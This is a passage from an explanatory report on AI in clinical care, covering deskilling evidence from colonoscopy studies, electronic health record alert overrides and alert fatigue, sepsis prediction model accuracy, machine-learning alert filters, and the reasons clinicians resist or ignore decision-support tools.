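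Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish drop may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. It may happen because they get used to waiting for the software's marks. Both teams cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI.

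But a Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the endoscopists did colonoscopies both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved, while the others showed no significant change. However, the doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

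Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also point out that endoscopists in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. The team considers unmeasured differences between the patients a more likely cause. The argument about size is persuasive, but excluding distraction would require a randomized comparison.

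### Losing a skill, being out of practice and never learning it

"Deskilling" can refer to three problems. An experienced doctor may lose a skill and need retraining to recover it. A doctor who is merely out of practice should recover after some work without the AI tool. A trainee who has always had the tool may never acquire the skill.

The colonoscopy studies can't fully separate a lasting loss of skill from a short period of rustiness. The Polish study had no period after the endoscopists stopped using AI, so it can't show whether they would have recovered. The Norwegian study had such a period but combined all of each endoscopist's colonoscopies from it. If someone did badly in the first ten and then recovered, the average over more than 100 would barely show it. Tracking results case by case after removing the AI would distinguish the two.

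Several authors worry most about trainees. *Deskilling dilemma* argues that doctors who see too few common cases early in training fail to develop pattern recognition. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that over-reliance may prevent early-career physicians from learning essential skills through experience. The argument is plausible, since someone who has never learned to read a scan unaided can't check a tool that reads it for them.

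In colonoscopy, however, the one direct comparison found the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six Polish endoscopists, three trained with AI and three without, on the first 1,000 colonoscopies each did after training, all without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They may have learned from the software what to look for, or its frequent alerts may have got them into the habit of inspecting the bowel more carefully.

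Although the study included 6,000 patients, it compared only three trainees with three others. One or two unusually talented trainees could account for the difference, and the researchers did not assign the training at random. The Norwegian results also provide some reassurance about less experienced doctors, but those doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. They were still learning, so they might have improved more without AI.

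These studies don't support conclusions about all of medicine. Finding a polyp is a visual task that an endoscopist repeats many times a week, and a doctor who asks an LLM for possible diagnoses hands over a different kind of work. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the evidence for loss of skill as a "signal" because it rests on the Polish study. Clinicians are more worried than this evidence justifies. In a US survey reported by ThePrint in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

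## What have years of computer alerts shown about clinicians' attention?

EHRs interrupted clinicians with automated warnings long before LLMs arrived, and the software logs how clinicians respond. These logs cover millions of alerts in ordinary practice and show that clinicians dismiss most of them. The logs alone don't show whether clinicians had stopped paying attention or had good reasons.

### How an alert fires

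Drug alerts fire when a prescription matches a fixed rule. Allergy rules often cover more than the recorded allergy. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe software at an Alabama hospital that also warns about related drugs, so a recorded morphine allergy triggers an alert for codeine. Reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccination, usually appear when a clinician opens the record of a patient whose age or diagnosis fits a rule.

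Sepsis alerts typically fire when a risk score passes a threshold. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, one widely used model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses its own threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

An override means dismissing an alert or deciding against its recommendation, but which actions are logged as overrides depends on the software. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) counted a reminder as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the linked set of orders. If a doctor closed the reminder and then ordered the same test from another screen, the reminder would not have counted as accepted.

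### What a high override rate can mean

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Estimates of inappropriate overrides varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%, so the pooled override rate is a poor guide to how many important warnings clinicians miss.

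Many overrides are probably justified. In 2023, prescribers at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as an allergen. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

But the prescribers overrode almost the same share of alerts whether the patient had received the drug before (98.9%) or not (98.8%). They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9% of other alerts. These rates would probably have differed more if prescribers had weighed each alert. Masud and colleagues suggest that some prescribers may override interruptive alerts automatically.

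Sometimes a doctor who overrides an alert is still following its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. These reasons aren't fully reliable, because a hurried doctor may pick whichever option is quickest. Physicians in Alabama told the researchers informally that they often selected a meaningless reason, such as the default.

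A randomized trial gives better evidence that an overridden alert can still influence care. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Primary care doctors overrode 59.6% and postponed 14.6%. Yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts received the recommended care, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors did not. Blood pressure also improved more in the alert group. Some doctors apparently took the advice but placed the order elsewhere or later.

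An override rate doesn't measure harm either. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* describes a review of over 2,000 patient charts at five Australian hospitals. Pharmacists found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient. If software had warned about all of them, about 185 of every 186 warnings would have been for drug combinations that did no harm.

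It is unclear whether drug interaction alerts prevent harmful interactions. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval includes both a substantial benefit and some harm. The lack of a clear benefit could mean that the alerts contained little useful information, that clinicians ignored the useful ones, or both.

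### Why most warnings of a rare condition are false

Even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when few patients have the condition. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the condition. It has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition and misses 4. It also flags 10% of the 980 patients who do not have it, which adds 98 false alerts. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, is 14%. In general,

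PPV = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)],

where p is the share of patients with the condition, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV only to 17%, whereas raising specificity to 98% would increase it to 45%.

In this example, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would act on the 16 true alerts and override the 98 false ones, for an override rate of 86%. That is higher than the pooled override rate for drug-interaction alerts. A clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time but would miss all 16 chances to help. Experience with such a tool therefore gives clinicians a reason to expect the next alert to be false.

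The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American EHR company. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients whose data had not been used to develop the model. It covered 38,455 hospitalized patients, 2,552 of whom had sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives its PPV as 12%, meaning that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

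A true alert may also come too late to be useful. In the Michigan data, only 183 of the 6,971 patients with alerts, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. The other patients with alerts who had sepsis were already getting timely treatment, so the alert was less useful for them.

According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers and Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently, and the researchers considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise. The sepsis model also performed poorly in a later meta-analysis, with an average AUROC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance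 and 1 is perfect. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

The second version, released in 2022, is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, PPV rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. The new version therefore gave about 3 to 7 false alarms for each true one, down from 6 to 13.

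These figures count each hospital visit once. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour if the patient has had no blood count. The researchers therefore excluded 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

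In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing clinicians the scores. The table shows their results and the 2021 results per 1,000 patients or visits.

| Per 1,000 patients or visits | Hypothetical tool | Epic version 1, Michigan | Epic version 2, Massachusetts |
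|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 20 | 66 | 29 |
| True alerts | 16 | 22 | 24 |
| False alerts | 98 | 159 | 187 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 44 | 5 |
| PPV | 14% | 12% | 11% |

The PPVs are similar, but the second version missed far fewer cases. The columns are not a fair comparison of the versions, because the Massachusetts data included emergency patients who went home, and the hospitals used different thresholds. The PPV also depends on the definition of sepsis. In Massachusetts, it fell to 6.8% under Medicare's definition for hospital quality reporting, which fewer patients meet.

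None of this shows whether the second version saves lives, which Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure. They also report, citing Epic, that more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Too many alerts, or too much repetition?

Alert fatigue usually means that clinicians pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many, or too many irrelevant ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which measures exposure rather than attention.

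Ray and colleagues explain why override rates are a poor measure of alert fatigue. If clinicians inappropriately override one type of alert, they may be misjudging that particular risk, or the message may be badly designed. Similarly high rates of inappropriate overrides for every type would be stronger evidence of fatigue. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

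Researchers have proposed two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. The other is desensitization, in which they respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. Reducing the number of irrelevant alerts should relieve overload, while changing an old alert's appearance might counter desensitization.

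Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to 2013. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload were the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of their alerts. The researchers could not review more than a million alerts for relevance, so they counted repeats for the same patient in the same year as probably uninformative.

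The amount of work clinicians had made no difference to how often they accepted reminders. Those with more patient visits than the median accepted 21.8% of reminders, and those with fewer accepted 20.6%. But the likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, on average, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

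The 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians, so it does not show what would happen if a hospital showed a particular doctor one more reminder. A lower acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer accepted reminders. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. With 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower rate, the number accepted would be only about 8% lower (4.2 × 0.7 = 2.9, compared with 3.2), and the confidence interval is wide enough to include no change in that number. This would be consistent with clinicians having time to act on only a limited number of reminders per visit, however many appear.

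Repeated overrides may not indicate fatigue either. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for the same patient that year, but a doctor who had a good reason the first time may still have it. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which conflicts with a simple overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that differences between patients explain this.

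To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders after their introduction. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a decline, which may be because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere later in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have become less responsive before these six were introduced.

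Other evidence on whether clinicians become desensitized to alerts is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that acceptance remained stable for an alert about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with a peak of 66% in between.

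The painkiller alert also shows that clinicians can respond selectively. They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before and, the study's totals imply, about 96% of the rest. For the Alabama allergy alerts, by contrast, earlier use of the drug made almost no difference. The painkiller alert appeared only 2,361 times in five years, but we can't tell whether its rarity, its relevance or something else made clinicians pay attention.

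Doctors' accounts suggest that alert fatigue involves several processes. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts, while others recognized them from a title or color and dismissed them without reading further. One doctor compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Some found alerts tiring because interpreting them took so much effort.

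Several interviewees described becoming desensitized. One said they paid attention again after a mistake but gradually slipped back into clicking through alerts. Ancker's study of six reminders did not find this kind of change over time, and interviews cannot establish how common it is. Some alerts that doctors dismissed within moments had still reminded them of something useful, so quick dismissal did not always feel like fatigue.

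Overload has somewhat better support than desensitization, but the support is mainly for an effect of too many alerts at once rather than of a busy day. In a chart review that Ancker and colleagues cite, only the number of noncritical alerts appearing at the same time predicted inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. But an influential earlier review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

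### Removing and redirecting alerts

Hospitals often try to solve the problem by removing alerts or changing when they appear, but judging the results by override rates can be misleading. In one before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had originally received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. Removing 500 that they always overrode would leave 70 accepted out of 500, an override rate of 86%. The pharmacists would be interrupted less often, but they would accept no more alerts than before.

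Reducing interruptions is still worthwhile, and a few alerts can cause a large share of them. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic, excluding drug-interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of the reviewed alerts caused nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023.

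The most frequent alert warned clinicians that nobody had verified a new patient's list of home medicines. It fired about 303,000 times, and clinicians took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians shared the task of verifying the list, and the alert interrupted physicians who opened it before the pharmacist had finished. Changing the timing or recipient of such an alert makes more sense than trying to persuade physicians to pay attention to it.

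Another alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo Clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic, so checking the software alone would not have explained the rise. Some other troublesome alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, so a hospital cannot freely remove them.

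Masud and colleagues estimate that a hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts by taking account of drugs the patient had already received. The lower figure is the safer starting point because it counts only patients who received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. Someone who took the drug before then may have developed the allergy from it. The researchers did not test suppression on live prescribing.

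Another option is tiering, which reserves interruptions for the most serious risks and shows other warnings less prominently. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have found tiering feasible. But feasibility does not show that patients benefit, and only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review measured clinical outcomes.

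Research on medication alerts also has quality problems. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal influences. If a hospital changes its alerts in spring, for example, a winter rise in respiratory infections could make the period before the change look worse for reasons unrelated to the alerts.

A stronger design introduces the change at different hospitals at different times, in random order. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* sets out such a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, with alerts only for interactions that experts consider relevant in intensive care. Its main outcome is how often patients are exposed to those interactions, which is a closer measure of patient safety than a count of clicks.

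Samal's blood-pressure trial suggests that there are ways to improve care other than removing alerts. The team designed its alert with users and included ready-made orders, but the alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the record and would not close without a response. One doctor asked the team to eliminate an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". In four cases, doctors seem to have ordered a medicine by mistake through the alert, so forcing a response can also cause errors.

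### Have machine-learning filters reduced the load?

Machine learning can reduce the number of false alarms, either by making the original prediction more accurate or by filtering alerts from another system. The new Epic model, an example of the first approach, roughly halved the number of false alarms per true one at the same sensitivity. Wong and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours after each one would further reduce their number, but this would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

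Some of the evidence for filters comes from devices that monitor patients continuously. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, caution that monitor alarms and EHR alerts need to be considered separately because they have different sources and require different responses. Results from one may therefore not apply to the other.

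*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* describes an AI filter for alerts from heart monitors implanted under the skin. Among 445 patients, the number of alerts that clinicians reviewed fell 41%, from 4,261 before the filter to 2,509 afterwards. But only part of this drop was due to the filter. Without it, clinicians would have received 3,516 alerts in the second period, already 17% fewer than before. The filter suppressed 1,007 of those, or about 29%.

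Simple rules can remove even more alerts. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, filters based on how abnormal a reading was and how long it lasted cut the median number of alerts per patient per day from 74 to 5. The study could not determine whether the filtered system would still catch patients who were getting worse.

That uncertainty matters because clinicians cannot respond to a warning they never see. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, suppose a filter removes 80% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones. About 20 false and 14 true alerts remain, so the PPV rises from 14% to 42%, but the tool now misses between five and six patients instead of four. If clinicians had been acting on 60% of the true alerts, they would have to act on more than 67% of those that remain for more patients to get help. Whether they would depends on how much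 their attention improves with fewer false alarms, which the alert counts in these filter studies do not measure.

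## Why do clinicians resist or ignore decision tools?

Clinicians resist decision tools for practical reasons, such as extra work and irrelevant interruptions, and for reasons to do with trust, status and blame. Only some of these reasons point to a fault in the tool.

### Forms of resistance

Resistance means refusing, avoiding, working around or routinely overriding a decision tool, for good or bad reasons. Open refusal is the easiest form to see. About 15,000 New York City nurses went on strike in January 2026, and their demands included limits on AI, according to the Associated Press article *Thousands of nurses go on strike at major New York City hospitals*. Researchers can study open refusal through strikes, contracts and meeting minutes, but these show organizations' positions, not how many clinicians would refuse a tool.

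Quiet non-use means ignoring an optional tool, as health professionals in New York did with about four fifths of their AI-drafted replies. Usage logs can measure it if they also count the occasions when the tool could have helped. They record routine overrides too, but usually without a reliable reason for them. Workarounds, such as asking a chatbot on a personal phone instead of using the hospital's software, are the hardest to count because researchers have to watch clinicians at work or ask them.

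Studies rarely measure what clinicians do with a tool. The scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found verified measures of workflow or process in only 13 of its records (4.7%). Surveys of attitudes are more common, but they predict use poorly. According to the systematic review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, 18 studies found that most respondents (64% to 86%) thought physicians who disagreed with an AI would follow their own judgment or ask a senior colleague. Yet participants in Hedman's eardrum experiment often gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

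Clinicians don't always use tools they view favorably. *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice* reviewed seven studies of AI or decision support. General practitioners rated the tools as useful in six of the studies, but their intention to use the tools was neutral in six and negative in one. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, a survey of more than 500 US nurses, found that nurses believed strongly in AI's potential but did not use it widely.

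One likely explanation is that these surveys ask about AI in general, while use depends on the particular tool and patient. A nurse may like the idea of AI but have no tool worth using, or dislike it but have no choice about using it. Surveys that ask about intentions also don't show what nurses actually do. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and classed 32.2% as resistant to AI, 26.8% as over-trusting and 41.0% as balanced. Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with the intention to override, but the study did not observe actual overrides. The association may also arise because nurses are expressing the same irritation when they say they are tired of alerts and when they say they intend to dismiss them.

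### Meehl and MYCIN

Clinicians resisted decision tools even before computers reached hospital wards. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' judgments with statistical formulas. The predictions included whether students would succeed, prisoners would break parole and psychiatric patients would improve. In nearly all the studies, the formulas did as well as the experts or better. Most clinicians still relied on their own judgment for such predictions afterward.

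MYCIN, a 1970s program from Stanford University, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, specialists rated its recommendations for ten patients with meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease experts. MYCIN never entered routine care. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) mentions its problems with usability and uptake.

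To use MYCIN, a doctor had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions, so inconvenience could explain much of its failure. Inconvenience is a weaker explanation for why clinicians neglected Meehl's formulas, some of which needed only simple arithmetic.

### Extra work and poor fit

Several recent sources put practical problems ahead of doubts about accuracy. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) cites a review of 41 primary care studies in which the most common barriers were too many alerts and disruption to clinicians' work. It also cites a study in which clinicians cared more about how well a tool fitted their workflow than about its technical accuracy. In a survey of 541 physicians described in the Royal College of Physicians' *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’*, the leading barrier, reported by 70%, was the inability of Britain's National Health Service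 (NHS) to integrate AI with its other systems, such as patient records.

*Translating AI to the Bedside* lists complaints about excessive clicks, pop-ups and screens that will not advance until the doctor responds to an alert. But only 13 of the studies in that review (11%) cited workflow as a barrier, so how important workflow seems depends on which studies a review includes and the questions those studies covered.

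A tool can also be fairly accurate and still create too much work. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. If so, these alerts are much more reliable than the sepsis alerts described earlier. But hospital policy requires bedside nurses to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. More accurate alerts would reduce this problem, and so would having someone else check them first. Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, said that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

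### Distrust after visible errors

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate, especially after seeing it err. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes the best-known research on this, in which Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, although it predicted outcomes significantly better than people did. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even when the tool was performing as well as expected.

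A sharp loss of trust is not always irrational. Suppose a doctor thinks a new tool is equally likely to be a good one, which is wrong 5% of the time, or a poor one, which is wrong 20% of the time. If its first output is wrong, the probability that it is the poor one rises to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%.

Each correct output then raises the odds that the tool is good by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, about 1.19. The doctor would need about eight correct outputs in a row to return to even odds. One early mistake can therefore reasonably outweigh several successes. If the tool already has a good record over hundreds of similar cases, one more mistake should make little difference, and rejecting the tool because of it looks more like aversion.

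In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists assessing cases of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, made more correct choices with AI guidance but still disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. The paper proposes algorithm aversion as an explanation. Experienced endoscopists seemed especially reluctant to trust the AI.

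But in 9% of their changes, participants switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one, even though the AI was right. Someone who just trusted their own judgment more than the AI's would have kept the correct answer. Indecision or difficulty interpreting the AI's display might explain these changes better. Other clinicians have shown the opposite of aversion. For example, the physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues continued to believe an AI's labels after seeing dozens of outcomes that contradicted them. Aversion probably affects some clinicians in some situations, but it doesn't explain resistance in general.

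### Lack of local validation

More than 90% of physicians want information about how a tool was validated, including evidence that it works, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. Often there is no randomized trial, the strongest kind of evidence. The paper cites an analysis of 521 AI medical devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which only 22 had been tested in one.

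Good results elsewhere don't show how a tool will perform in a particular hospital. The X-ray tool in Rainey's study and the newer Epic sepsis model, for example, both did better in some settings than in others. So it is reasonable for clinicians to ask for a local test before they rely on a tool. Hospitals often have to run these tests themselves because no single body approves every AI tool, as Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, points out in Scientific American.

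Evidence that a tool works may also reduce resistance. In the systematic review *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, validation in randomized trials and previous use of the system were among the main factors that increased confidence.

### Professional judgment and standing

Some clinicians may resist AI because it threatens their sense of what makes them a doctor or nurse. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany about how AI might affect their expertise, confidence and professional role. It combined the answers into an "identity threat" score.

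The researchers predicted that people with more positive expectations of AI would feel less threatened by it, but found no significant association. A doctor can expect AI to improve diagnosis and still worry about what will be left for doctors to do. Students felt more threatened than clinicians, which fits poorly with the idea that resistance comes mainly from senior doctors protecting their status. The participants were volunteers, and the survey did not measure whether those who felt threatened used AI less.

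The review *Artificial intelligence in primary care* reports clinicians' concerns about keeping decision-making authority alongside questions about who is responsible if the AI is wrong. Doctors who have to answer for a decision have good reason to want the power to make it, so their wish for control isn't only about status.

### What colleagues think

Clinicians may also avoid AI, or hide their use of it, because they expect colleagues to think less of them. Yang and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read one of three vignettes about a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. The table shows their average ratings of the doctor.

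| The doctor in the vignette | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Patient's healthcare experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no generative AI | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| Used it to verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Used it as the main decision tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Using AI only for verification removed a little over half of the clinical-skill penalty. Participants still rated AI's usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and rated a version customized for their institution at 4.96.

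Some of the penalty may be fair, since a doctor who hands the main decision to an AI might be less skilled. But the doctor who used it as a check was also rated almost a full point lower. The study took place in August and September 2024, and the stigma may have weakened as more doctors have started using AI. The study also measured opinions of an invented doctor, so it can't show how many real clinicians avoid AI because of the stigma.

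### Fear of blame

Liability comes up repeatedly in reviews of clinicians' concerns. In *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, which covers mental health care, clinicians wanted clear guidance on who would be accountable for decisions influenced by AI. Several of the studies also suggest that clinicians may hold back because they feel unprepared to evaluate or explain a tool rather than because they reject it. Neither finding shows how much fear of blame affects clinicians' actual use of these tools.

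Fear of blame can also lead clinicians to follow a tool. Doctors have a reason to ignore advice if they expect criticism for following it when it is wrong, but also a reason to comply with a warning if they expect to have to justify ignoring it, whatever a jury would decide.

Scientific American describes the pressure to comply with alerts in a case from Nevada. An alert flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her failing kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway. A physician who overheard them instead ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure.

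The alert may have been correct despite Hart's refusal, because a patient with kidney failure can have sepsis and still be at risk from a routine dose of fluids. The danger came from applying the protocol without considering her kidneys, and Hart had to defy a colleague to point this out. In the Romanian survey, the nurses most resistant to AI also reported the least psychological safety, meaning confidence that they can speak up without being punished. The survey measured both at a single point in time, so it can't show whether low psychological safety leads to resistance.

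### Nurses' objections

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing care they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said the results did not match their own assessments. About 12% of nurses had computer-generated handoffs, the reports that pass a patient's care to the next nurse, and 48% of those nurses said the reports did not match their assessments. A union official in Michigan had seen handoffs that omitted COVID-19 or a severely weakened immune system.

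The union was calling for a pause on AI in health care, and members with complaints may have been more likely to respond. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right. But even software that is usually accurate poses a problem if nurses can't correct it. Where hospitals used scores to predict complications, outcomes or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgment.

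The union also objects to how hospitals use the results. If software underestimates how ill patients are, a ward may get too few nurses. The nurses then fall behind in updating the records the software relies on, which can make the next estimate worse. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* adds that automated monitoring produces too many alerts, misses patients who are getting worse and helps employers move nurses away from the bedside.

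These objections are partly about jobs and staffing, but that doesn't make them irrelevant to safety. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) explains that the union accepts that AI could help its members and wants more control over how hospitals introduce it. Some nurses have won such control. The contract that ended the strike at NewYork-Presbyterian in February 2026 limits the use of AI (HealthDay, *Final Group of Striking Nurses Returns to Work in New York*, 2026). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital also won protections on AI use in their new contract (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026).

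### Barrier or information?

Hospitals and developers often treat resistance as a barrier to overcome. This makes sense if the tool is accurate and useful, because patients lose the benefit when clinicians reject it. The endoscopists who disregarded correct indications of Barrett's disease are an example.

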